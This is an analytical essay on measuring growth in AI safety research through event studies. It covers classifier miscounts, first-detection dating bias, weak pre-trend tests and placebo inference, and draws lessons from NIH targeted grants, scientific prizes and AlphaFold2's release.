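In the tracker, safety papers made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. Their number rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. Part of that increase came too early to be a response to the announcements of that period. ICLR 2024 stopped taking submissions in late September 2023, before Anthropic published its monosemanticity paper, and ICLR supplied about a quarter of the papers that the three conferences accepted in 2024.

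Dating each paper by its submission deadline would be better than dating it by year, but it would still give only three dates a year. Anthropic's October paper and OpenAI's December grants both fell between the ICLR deadline in September and the ICML deadline around the start of February, so the effects of the two events cannot be separated using conference deadlines.

*Whose Safety?* gives a second count, from ten conferences. Its shares for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4%, compared with 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1% in the tracker. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because about 59% of the papers in the second count come from three conferences that the tracker also covers. Both counts also relied on DeepSeek's language models and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, so a mistake in the shared definitions would affect both.

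The tracker's makers also searched papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. Papers with no detected link account for about 85% of the growth between those years.

That suggests most of the growth came from people outside the specialist safety organisations, though they may still have had funding. Gnewuch and colleagues examined acknowledgements at ten top AI conferences and found funders for 61% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, with 51% having public or non-profit money and 10% industry money. If safety papers are similar, many of the 804 papers without a link in 2026 had a funder too, perhaps a national science agency that a list of safety funders would leave out. The 61% and the tracker's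 figure for linked papers are both lower bounds, because authors don't always name their funders and the tracker covered only first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements.

A link doesn't prove that there was a grant, because an author's employment at a tracked laboratory creates a link even if nobody offered new money for the topic. Acknowledgements of a specific programme are more useful for an event study, since an analyst can compare them with that programme's award dates.

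### When the classifier misses papers

A dispute over *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* shows how a count can go wrong. The review covered safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Its final set had 80 papers, 19 of them on interpretability. A Google DeepMind researcher checked the project's data file and reported that it missed about half of his team's interpretability output and wrongly labelled two other papers as interpretability.

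The reviewers answered that the file contained a language model's draft labels, and that their final list had both papers in other categories. They conceded that the list was missing papers, because their search found a paper only if the company's website linked to it or its title on the preprint server contained one of their chosen terms. They declined to add the missing papers because a list corrected for only one company would have treated companies inconsistently. An earlier version had also left out relevant papers because of an error in their code.

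Gaps like these matter a great deal when comparing companies, but they matter in an event study mainly if the share of missed papers changes over time. If a search finds half the papers on a topic in every month, the constant for that topic absorbs the shortfall and the estimated growth rates are still correct. But suppose a topic has 20 papers a month throughout, and the search finds 10 of them before an event and 15 after it because more authors now use the search terms in their titles. The study would then report a 50% rise when only the wording had changed. This is likely with result events, since a well-known paper often introduces a name for its method that others adopt. A language model that reads abstracts depends less on exact words, though it may also recognise a topic more easily once the topic has a standard name.

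The definition of a category can also produce growth. Adversarial robustness research studies inputs designed to make a model fail. *Whose Safety?* counts it as reliability research when the model is a narrow image classifier and as safety research when it is a language model. A group that switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore enters the safety count while studying much the same problem. Such groups probably account for some of the growth since 2023.

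The same study checked its labels by running a sample of papers through a second language model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first step, which screened out everything unrelated to safety or ethics. They agreed on 85% at the second step, where they judged whether the concern was a real goal of the paper or a side note. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for the second step. This is partly because 77% of papers passed that step, which makes chance agreement high. A measure less sensitive to the imbalance gave 0.79. One of the researchers reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the study's main model in 29, but this check would have missed papers that both models misjudged.

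An analyst studying a single event could make a more direct check by hand-labeling one random sample of papers from before the event and another from after it, then comparing the classifier's error rates on the two.

### Why papers cannot supply the event date

Some studies give each researcher a separate event date, the first month in which a classifier assigns one of their papers to the new category. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method, called first-detection dating, creates an apparent rise in output where none exists. They were responding to a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which asked whether scientists post more preprints once they start using language models and dated the start by the first abstract that a detector flagged.

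Take a researcher whose monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with a constant mean $\mu$. A classifier flags each paper with probability $p$, whatever the paper contains. A standard property of the Poisson distribution is that the flagged and unflagged papers then form two independent Poisson counts, with means $\mu p$ and $\mu(1-p)$. In the month before the supposed switch there are no flagged papers, because a flagged paper would have made the switch earlier. Only the unflagged ones remain, so the expected output is $\mu(1-p)$. After the switch no such condition applies, and the expected output is $\mu$. With the month before the switch as the baseline, the coefficient for every later month is

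$$\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu(1-p)} = -\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.2$ this is 0.223, a false rise of 25%. It is the same for prolific and unproductive researchers, since $\mu$ cancels.

In the month of the switch itself, the researcher has at least one flagged paper by definition, and the expected output is

$$\mu(1-p) + \frac{\mu p}{1 - e^{-\mu p}}$$

For a researcher who averages half a paper a month, with $p = 0.2$, expected output is 0.4 papers in the month before the switch, 1.45 in the month of the switch and 0.5 in each month afterwards. A plot would show a spike, then a plateau above the baseline. Kusumegi and colleagues left the month of the switch out of their published plot. When Renault and colleagues put it back, the plot showed a sharp spike.

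Renault and colleagues then simulated 100,000 authors over 30 months, with steady average output and no effect, and repeated this 1,000 times. With first-detection dating, the usual test showed a significant rise in 99.8% of cases. When they assigned the dates at random, it did so in 4.9%, about what a test at the 5% level should give.

They also rebuilt the original study from preprint records and reran it with three placebos, in which the flag could not reflect a real change.

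| Version | Average coefficient after the "switch" | Implied rise |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model detector, as in the original study | 0.36 | 43% |
| Abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| The same detector, in a period that ended before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The random flags gave 0.31 at $p = 0.2$, more than the 0.223 the formula predicts. Real output probably varies more from month to month than a Poisson count, so a month without a flag is an even stronger sign of low output. Renault and colleagues claim only that this design would show a rise whether or not language models change productivity.

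The same bias would arise if an analyst dated each researcher's move into interpretability by their first interpretability paper and asked whether they then published more. A perfect classifier would not remove it, because the date would still depend on the researcher's output. Counting only interpretability papers would make the bias worse, because everyone's count before the switch would be zero by definition.

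The event date therefore has to come from outside the papers, for example from the day a laboratory published its result or a funder announced its awards. Contaldi (2026) used calendar dates for this reason in a study of how AI agents affected preprint numbers, but notes that a single date for everyone gives the response of a whole population rather than that of an individual who adopts the new tool. Exposure needs similar care, and an analyst can fix it in advance from what each researcher had published up to a year before the event.

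### How much flat leads prove

Once the date is fixed, the usual check is whether the leads are close to zero. For small topics this check is very weak. Take an exposed topic with 10 papers a month and a comparison topic with 20, both varying as Poisson counts. The standard error of a single lead is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}} = 0.55$$

To be significant at the 5% level, the lead must be at least about 1.07 in size, which means the exposed topic must nearly triple relative to the comparison topic.

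Pooling months makes the test more sensitive. If the analyst compares the last two half-years before the event, with about 60 and 120 papers in each, the standard error falls to 0.22 and the threshold to 0.44, a relative gain of 55% in six months. The test would still miss a trend of that size half the time. If the trend then continued, the exposed topic would gain another 55% in the half-year after the event, and the analyst would attribute all of that gain to the event.

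*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of recent research on such comparisons, cites Jonathan Roth's simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals. In these simulations, trends that the usual tests would detect only half the time often produced a bias at least as large as the estimated effect.

Testing many leads jointly can make a trend harder to detect, as Borusyak and colleagues warn. To be significant at the 5% level, the test statistic has to exceed 3.8 with one lead and 21 with twelve. A single slope, or a comparison of two half-years, is more likely to reveal a steady trend than twelve separate monthly coefficients.

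The estimate can also be further off when a topic passes the test. Suppose a topic grows by 25% each half-year, with expected counts of 80, 100 and 125, while its comparison topic stays flat and the event has no effect. By chance, only 85 papers appear in the middle half-year, which serves as the baseline. Measured growth is then 6% before the event, so the topic passes, but 47% after it. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) finds that samples that pass even though the trends differ tend to give particularly bad estimates. If the trends are parallel, selecting samples that pass does not make the average estimate worse.

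In simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), samples that passed a pre-trend test gave fewer false positives. With no true effect and a trend difference of 0.10 standard deviations per period, 71.7% of all samples gave a false positive, compared with 24.9% of those that passed, which is still about five times the nominal 5%. With 1,000 units, the test had only a 63% chance of detecting a trend difference half as large, and no study of alignment will have 1,000 topics.

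Borusyak and colleagues test the leads separately from the main estimate, using only observations that no event has affected. This avoids the selection problem if the errors are independent and have equal variance. Paper counts are unlikely to meet either condition, because counts for larger topics vary more and a conference deadline affects neighbouring months.

*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst names the largest difference in trend that would be harmless, and the test requires evidence that the actual difference is smaller. The method's developers applied it to data from a 2004 study of policing and crime and concluded that the reported effects might come from trend differences that ordinary tests had missed. In the example with 60 and 120 papers per half-year, even if the estimated difference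 were exactly zero, the test could rule out only relative gains above about 44% per half-year. Many alignment topics have too few papers to pass such a test, but failing it would at least show that the evidence for similar trends is weak.

*Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) stresses that even a better test of the leads cannot establish with certainty that trends would stay parallel in later months. Two topics can grow together for years and then diverge because of a new open model or a large hiring round unrelated to the event.

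### False kinks and contaminated leads

Analysts often judge an event study by eye, reading flat leads followed by rising lags as an effect and a straight line through the event date as a trend. Roth (2026), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, shows that software for some newer methods can make a straight line look like a break. He simulated 100 units over 26 periods, 16 of them before the event. The event had no effect, but outcomes in the exposed half of the units rose by 0.5 more per period than in the other half. The table gives the coefficients his formulas imply for the periods around the event.

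| Method, with default settings | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

The econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna compare each period before the event with the period immediately before that one, but every later period with the last one before the event. A steady trend therefore gives flat leads and rising lags. Borusyak and colleagues measure leads from the earliest period and lags from the average of all periods before the event, so the same trend appears to drop at the event date.

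An option in the Callaway and Sant'Anna software measures every period from the same baseline, which restores the straight line. For the other method, Roth suggests measuring both leads and lags from the average before the event, or plotting the leads separately. If trends are parallel, the estimated effects are valid under either method and only the visual check is misleading.

Pooling events with different dates can distort the leads. Abraham and Sun (2018) show in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that when effects differ between events, the coefficient on a lead can pick up effects from other periods.

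A pooled linear regression can estimate a trend before the event where none exists, even with only three topics and three months. In an invented example, topic A has its event in month 2 and immediately gains 5 papers. Topic B has its event in month 3 and gains nothing that month. Topic C has no event, and none of the three has any underlying trend. With the month before each event as the baseline, the regression estimates a lead coefficient of +2 papers for two months before the event, which is 0.4 times the difference between the immediate effects on A and B. An analyst would wrongly conclude that papers were falling before the event.

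Abraham and Sun found this problem in survey data on 2,813 patients. In the pooled regression, going to hospital appeared to lower people's medical spending and raise their earnings. When they estimated effects separately for each group of patients with the same event date and then averaged them, both effects changed sign. Separate regressions for the three alignment events avoid this problem. An average effect would also be hard to interpret because the events are a new method, a grant programme and the closure of a team.

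### Inference with one exposed topic

Standard errors for a regression usually assume many exposed units, but each alignment event may have only one exposed topic. Placebo tests offer another way to judge whether an estimate is unusual. The analyst pretends that each comparison topic was the exposed one, runs the same regression for it, and sees where the real estimate ranks. With $J$ placebo topics, the p-value is

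$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of placebo estimates at least as large as the real one}}{1 + J}$$

"Large" here means large in absolute value. With 19 placebo topics, an exposed topic that ranks first has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and one that ranks second has a p-value of 0.10.

The tracker divides safety into 17 topics, which allows at most 16 placebos. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/17, or 0.059, so even the largest break would miss the conventional 5% level. Seven of the 17 topics also have fewer than 30 papers in eight years. A topic this small can triple by chance, from one paper to three, and a few such topics can push a real response down the ranking. Dividing each estimate by its standard error before ranking reduces this problem. Adding placebo topics from the rest of machine learning would help more, though they may follow different trends.

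The p-value is meaningful only if, without the event, the exposed topic would have been no more likely than the others to rank first. A topic that was already growing unusually fast breaks this condition. The analyst can check for this by using a placebo date, such as one a year before the event. If the topic also ranks first at that date, its growth was probably unusual before the announcement.

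An analyst can also compute a p-value from placebo dates. Suppose the analyst has 48 months of data before the event and compares the 12 months on each side of a date. There are 25 placebo dates whose windows end before the real event, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or about 0.04. That overstates the evidence, because only two of those 24-month windows fit into 48 months without overlapping. The early windows also cover a time when the field was much smaller and its counts more erratic.

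With five outcomes and three events, an analyst runs fifteen tests. If the tests were independent and no event had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 54%. Choosing one main outcome, one window and one set of comparison topics before looking at the data limits the risk of a false positive.

### Deadlines and changes at the preprint server

NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May, ICML in late January and ICLR in late September or early October, and many authors post a preprint around the time they submit. OpenAI's Superalignment team dissolved in the same month as the NeurIPS deadline, so a rise in preprints around that event would mean little by itself. The month constants don't remove seasonal peaks specific to one topic. To account for these, the analyst can give each topic its own offset for each calendar month, or compare the months after the event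 with the same months a year earlier. Both methods need at least a year of earlier data, preferably several, so they don't work for a topic that barely existed a year before the event. They also fail if a conference moves its deadline.

Contaldi's model of monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, includes offsets of this kind and a term for the number of weekdays. He estimates that a month with 23 weekdays has about 13% more submissions than one with 20. That difference is as large as some effects researchers might hope to find with an event study, although using comparison topics should remove most of it.

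Event windows that extend into 2026, including two years of follow-up after the May 2024 event, overlap with a larger disturbance, the rapid rise in arXiv submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. Contaldi finds a break in growth between December 2025 and February 2026, after companies released models that can work autonomously for long periods. An AI agent did his analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction, so the more detailed results need an independent check, but the near doubling comes from arXiv's own figures.

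The break does not appear in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence and language processing, which had been growing at 47% and 44% a year. From December 2025 to September 2026, language processing was 21% below its earlier trend, while machine learning and mathematics were 5.5% and 26.5% above theirs. Even after adjusting for earlier growth rates, an analyst comparing an agenda mostly listed under language processing with one mostly listed under machine learning could find a relative fall of about a quarter that was unrelated to any alignment event.

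arXiv has also changed its rules. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter can make at most two new submissions per calendar month, and rejected ones count towards the limit. A group with a third paper ready must wait or have a co-author submit it, which could move papers from a deadline month into the next. Contaldi saw no visible drop in total volume in the first three weeks. The limit applies to the account that submits, so public records of authorship don't show which papers it delayed.

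Other rules affect particular groups of papers. According to The Decoder, arXiv now relies on prior peer review, rather than moderators' discretion, to decide which review articles and position papers to admit in computer science. This could lower the count for agendas that consist largely of argument. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas an institutional email address used to be enough. If a study measures an event's effect by the number of newcomers to a topic, a drop caused by this rule could look like a loss of interest.

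## Targeted grants and prizes in other sciences

Researchers have measured how scientists respond to grants and prizes in fields much larger than alignment. The closest parallel to a grant programme for an alignment topic is the NIH's request for applications, which reserves money for research on a named subject. Prizes are a looser parallel to announcements of results. A prize shows other scientists that a committee of experts valued a piece of work, but the work may be years old.

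### How far money moves scientists

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make biomedical scientists change what they study. NIH grants commonly go to scientists who propose their own ideas in open competitions, but the calls he studied specified the topic. In an earlier account of the work, Myers wrote that each call reserved roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

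NIH staff told Myers that the topics came partly from requests by Congress and partly from areas where the agency had no active grants. If a funder picks a topic because scientists have neglected it, research on that topic was probably not growing fast beforehand. An alignment funder that backs a topic soon after a celebrated result is more likely to pick one that was already growing, which makes it harder for an event study to separate the effect of the funding from the existing growth.

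To measure how close a call was to a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It scores two documents by the terms they share:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_{j,a}\,\lambda_{j,b}}{f_j}$$

Here $\lambda_{j,a}$ measures how prominent term $j$ is in document $a$, and $f_j$ measures how common the term is across all documents. Rarer terms add more to the score. For example, if "dengue" is a hundred times rarer than "vaccine" but just as prominent in both documents, it adds a hundred times as much.

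Myers then looked at which scientists applied, using 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call. The average chance of applying was about 5.5 in 10,000. It depended heavily on closeness, but mostly at the very top of the scale, so a call made almost no difference to most scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

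Money had a smaller effect than closeness on the chance of applying. In one regression in Myers's appendix, a one-standard-deviation increase in closeness raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while the same increase in the size of the purse raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. In the other regressions that put both on a standard scale, the effect of closeness was about three to nine times that of money.

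A larger purse also attracts more rivals, which makes the effect of the purse easy to underestimate. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's number of competitors from the other scientists' closeness to the call, and added that number to the regression. Without this control, the estimated effect of the purse was only 2.4 in 10,000.

The cost of changing research direction is the extra money that makes a more distant project as attractive as a closer one, and it can be estimated by comparing the effects of funding and distance on a project's appeal. Myers found that scientists would give up a fourfold increase in expected funding to avoid a change of one standard deviation in direction. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could in principle quadruple it by making four times as many awards to the same pool of applicants, instead of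 making each grant larger.

One standard deviation is a small change. In Myers's example, a team has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away, about as far as scientists move on average, would be testing a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys.

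The Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes a working-paper abstract that put this cost at an extra $1 million a year, and Myers's earlier account gives roughly $4 million for a 30% change. The published article's abstract describes the funding needed for a small change only as substantial.

Award sizes also suggest that scientists find it hard to change topics. If it were easy, they would enter whichever competition paid more, targeted or open, until both paid the same. In Myers's robustness tests, targeted grants were about 8–9% larger than open grants in the same research area and year, and 12–22% larger when he compared grants to the same scientist. Some of this premium may instead have compensated scientists for working on topics they disliked, which is plausible if the agency was filling gaps in research.

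### Winners and losers

A call for proposals can attract applications without changing anyone's research, because applicants may propose work they already planned to do. Myers therefore asked what winners did that they would not have done without the grant.

To find losing applicants whose proposals were as good as the winners', Myers used the fact that an NIH applicant's chances depend partly on the budget. If two proposals are equally good, but one falls just within its competition's budget and the other just outside, the difference in what the two applicants do afterwards is a fair estimate of the grant's effect. He measured how far each of 4,949 targeted applications and 29,488 open ones was from being funded. A difference of one standard deviation in this measure changed the chance of winning a targeted grant by about 17 percentage points, and an open one by about 25.

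Winners published more than losers of equal quality, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years, as Myers reported in his earlier account. The average grant in his data paid about $0.4 million in its first year and $1.9 million over its lifetime, which suggests nearly five years of funding. The effect therefore faded at about the time the funding ended, as one would expect if the winners had changed topics for the money.

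The gap between winners and losers may also have closed because the losers caught up. Rejected applicants could revise their proposals and submit them to an open competition, and the NIH data do not link the two applications. Because of the completion lag, winners who worked on the topic until their grants ended should have kept publishing extra papers for a while afterwards. A gap that closes by the fourth or fifth year is, if anything, a little early, so later funding for the losers is a plausible partial explanation. An analyst studying alignment grants should therefore plot the two groups separately as well as the difference between them.

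The analyst also has to follow every rejected applicant, including those who leave the field. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding line. Rejected applicants who applied again went on to have a higher citation impact than applicants who won the first time. This is probably a selection effect, because rejected applicants whose research goes well are more likely to reapply. An alignment study that followed only the rejected applicants who were still publishing on the topic would make rejection look harmless in the same way.

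Targeted funding may also change proposals more than it changes research. In the survey *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, many researchers said they tailor their topics to what they expect funders to support. One described large proposals written for income, a small part of which pays for the research the applicants care about. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting publications in European and NIH programmes, and found that funders' strategies clearly changed which projects got money but had a more moderate effect on what researchers published. Counting award abstracts in alignment would probably overstate a call's effect on research for the same reason.

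Researchers who do move may produce weaker work outside their specialism. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that shifts prompted by targeted funding could reduce the impact of research. Myers's results show little sign of this. In the estimates using the budget comparison, winning a targeted grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 5–18%, and the effect did not differ significantly from that of an open grant. But a journal's impact factor is a poor guide to the quality of any one paper in it.

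### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi's *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. It counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. This link is loose because it gives about four topics per award, and the committee may have had only one of them in mind.

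For each prizewinning topic, the researchers chose five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize. They picked these from up to 40 candidates whose growth had been most similar, so that the winners and their matches did not differ significantly, on average, on any of six measures, including papers, citations and new entrants. This held for every year from ten years before the prize through the prize year.

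Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than matched topics. The study's abstract gives these figures for the first five to ten years, but they are the values for year ten. By year five, the gaps on the study's six measures ranged from 17% to 30%.

The matched topics also grew substantially. If the coefficients in the main regression are differences in logarithms, as in the rest of the analysis, the matched topics had about 84% more papers a year in the decade after the prize than in the decade before. Papers on prizewinning topics more than doubled, but that was only about 24% more papers than if those topics had grown as fast as their matches.

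These are averages over thousands of topics. When the researchers compared each prizewinning topic with its five matches, 60% had grown more than the matches. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the result for a single topic would be weak evidence of whether prizes work, and an alignment event usually offers only one topic.

### Whether the growth began before the prize

The study's plots show a flat line before the prize and a gap that opens in the following year. The line is flat because the researchers chose comparison topics that had been growing at the same rate as the prizewinning topics. The plots therefore cannot show whether prizewinning topics were already growing faster than other topics in their discipline.

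Matching of this kind can also create a gap after the event. Suppose topics that attract prizes tend to grow by 8% a year and other topics by 4%. An ordinary topic that has kept pace with a prizewinning one for a decade has probably had some luck, and from then on it might grow by 6%. After ten years the prizewinning topic would be 21% ahead even if the prize had done nothing:

$$\left(\frac{1.08}{1.06}\right)^{10} = 1.21$$

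The gap would begin in the first year after the prize, as it does in the study. Matching on ten years and six measures reduces the role of luck more than matching on one or two would, so luck may account for only a small part of the 40%.

The researchers ran a placebo test, but it would not detect this problem. They picked a pretend winner from each set of candidates, repeated the comparison, and found no unusual growth. Neither the pretend winners nor their matches had won a prize, so any earlier luck would fade at the same rate in both groups. A committee may also have recognised promise that did not yet show up in paper counts. The researchers describe the link between prizes and growth as non-causal.

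### Signal or payment

The study reports that funding does not account for the growth, and also that topics grew more when the prize came with money. These findings are compatible because "funding" here means NIH grants to anyone working on the topic, whereas the prize money was a payment included in the award, usually to one person.

To test whether funding explained the growth, the researchers examined the 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH grants. These topics had no more grants than the matched topics before the prize, and their number of grants stayed flat afterwards while their papers multiplied. This is fairly good evidence that a surge in NIH grants did not drive the growth. The test leaves out funding from universities, charities, companies and other governments, and it counts links between grants and papers, not dollars. For the period after the prize, the researchers also report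 only how the topics compare with their own past. If grants to the matched topics fell over the same years, the prizewinning topics gained funding relative to them.

Prize money was only weakly associated with growth. After adjusting for the prize's visibility, its age and other factors, the study found that prize money was associated with a 1.9% larger increase in citation growth. Each standard deviation in the recency of the honoured work was associated with a 14.6% larger increase. A payment to one winner could hardly explain the growth, since most of the extra papers came from people who received nothing. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time.

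Prizes therefore look more like signals than payments. The money may be part of the signal, because a large prize attracts press coverage and suggests that the topic matters. It may also encourage people who hope to win a similar prize. The importance of recency fits a third explanation, that researchers were still responding to the original result and would have kept entering the field without the prize.

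A sharper test would separate awards by what the money is for. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* distinguishes purely honorific prizes from those meant to pay for future research, such as the Louis-Jeantet Prize for Medicine. If the funding mattered, prizes that pay for research should produce more growth, and that growth should appear first among the winners' own collaborators. The prize study recorded whether a prize included money and roughly how much, so its data cannot separate the two kinds.

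### From biomedicine to machine learning

Myers's finding about closeness probably applies to alignment too, and it makes one of the predicted patterns harder to interpret. Researchers close to a method should be the first to respond to a result, but if they are also the most likely to apply for a grant, an analyst cannot tell from their response alone whether the result or the grant caused it. The analyst would have to compare eligible and ineligible researchers who were equally close to the method beforehand, perhaps using a similarity score like the one for the NIH calls. Newcomers from distant fields are more informative because small grants should rarely attract them. If many arrive soon after a modest grant programme, something other than the money probably brought them.

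The timing of the fade, measured relative to the length of the grant, should carry over to alignment research. If the response among winners ends when their funding ends, that suggests money drove it, whether the grant lasted one year or five. The prize study suggests that a response without much money might keep growing for a decade and come mainly from people who were never paid.

The size of the switching cost in biology may not apply to machine learning. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher can often start on a new topic with a public model, existing code and rented computing time, and may have a paper within a year. A given sum could therefore move researchers much further from their current topics than it does in biology. The difference is smaller for experiments on very large models, where access to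 compute may decide who can take part.

Potential entrants to alignment also differ from the researchers studied in other sciences. Myers and Tham surveyed professors and found that longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Many potential entrants to alignment are students or company staff, who have less invested in an old topic but also less job security if a new one fails.

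Nobody seems to have estimated the switching cost for machine learning. Myers could estimate it for biomedicine because he had records of who applied to each of many funding calls, which offered different amounts of money. A single programme such as OpenAI's offers only one amount, so even a complete list of its applicants would not show how many more people would have applied for twice the money.

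## AlphaFold2 and LLaMA as releases by company laboratories

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021. Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023. Neither release came with a grant programme, so grants cannot explain why researchers responded. But neither is purely a result event, because each company also gave researchers a tool. Finding one protein's structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, so a free prediction that does part of the same job helps researchers somewhat as a grant would.

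### News of a result and access to a tool

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that governs what the protein does. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape used to take months or years of experiments. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested computer predictions against structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its assessors treated a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experimental result. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

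After 2018, many people may have expected DeepMind to win again, but not by so much. In *AI revolutions in biology* (2021), the structural biologists Perrakis and Sixma wrote that most of their colleagues had not expected to see the problem solved in their lifetimes. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, also calls AlphaFold2's performance unanticipated. People cannot prepare for news they don't expect, so any earlier difference between exposed and comparison proteins probably reflects an existing trend.

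Only the news of AlphaFold2, in November 2020, was a surprise. DeepMind released the code and the first predictions in July 2021. In the months between, a laboratory about to start a long experiment could have waited to see whether a prediction would become available. A study that dates the event from July 2021 therefore has to allow for anticipation from the previous November.

The gap between the dates also helps to distinguish belief in a result from use of a tool. Computer scientists who wanted to build a rival could start in November 2020, because they only needed to know that accurate prediction was possible. Biologists who needed a predicted structure had to wait until July 2021. A response that began between the two dates would suggest belief, while one that began only after July would suggest use.

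One possible example of a response to the news alone comes from the Baker laboratory. Kleywegt and Velankar (2022), in *Whither structural biologists?*, note that it published a method of similar accuracy in July 2021, at the same time as DeepMind published its own. The laboratory may already have done much of the work before the news, so the timing is only suggestive.

The evidence that researchers used AlphaFold2's predictions is much clearer. Many structural biologists work out a protein's structure from the pattern produced by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. This is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. The two proteins must generally share at least 30% of their amino acid sequence. Hill and Stein compared newly solved structures that had a sufficiently similar protein in the public archive with those that did not.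 Just before the predictions came out, researchers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often for the first group. The gap began to close only after July 2021, and by early 2024 it was below 10 points.

Researchers who use the technique are also encouraged to report which structure they started from. In the quarter before the release, only four structures listed an AlphaFold prediction, which Hill and Stein attribute to typing errors or private access. By early 2024, over 50% of structures without a close relative listed one, compared with about 10% of those with a close relative.

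DeepMind released the predictions in stages. The first batch had over 360,000 predictions from 21 organisms, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. DeepMind added about 560,000 more in December 2021 and predictions for nearly all other known proteins in July 2022. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* gives a total of over 214 million. July 2021 is still the best single date for access, because from then on laboratories could run the code themselves.

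Analysts can misread an event-study plot if they overlook the delay between a tool's announcement and its availability. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) dates AlphaFold's release to 2020 and examines whether structural biologists then worked more with computer scientists. It finds no significant effect in 2020 and attributes this to publication delays. A simpler explanation is that the tool was announced only in November 2020 and was not available until 2021.

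### What researchers did with the predictions

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. Researchers deposited structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021 as before, or slightly faster, even though they could now get predictions for free. Over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

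But this count has no comparison group. Cryo-electron microscopy, another way of determining protein structures, was spreading over the same years and could have masked a fall.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how confidently AlphaFold2 predicted their structures. AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100, and they defined a protein's coverage as the share of its amino acids that score at least 70. Average coverage was 87%. Nearly every protein got a prediction, so there was no untreated group, and they used coverage to measure how strongly each protein was treated. Their regression followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025, with a constant for each protein and each year. It also let the effects of seven pre-release characteristics, such as a protein's length and how many structures it already had, change after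 the release.

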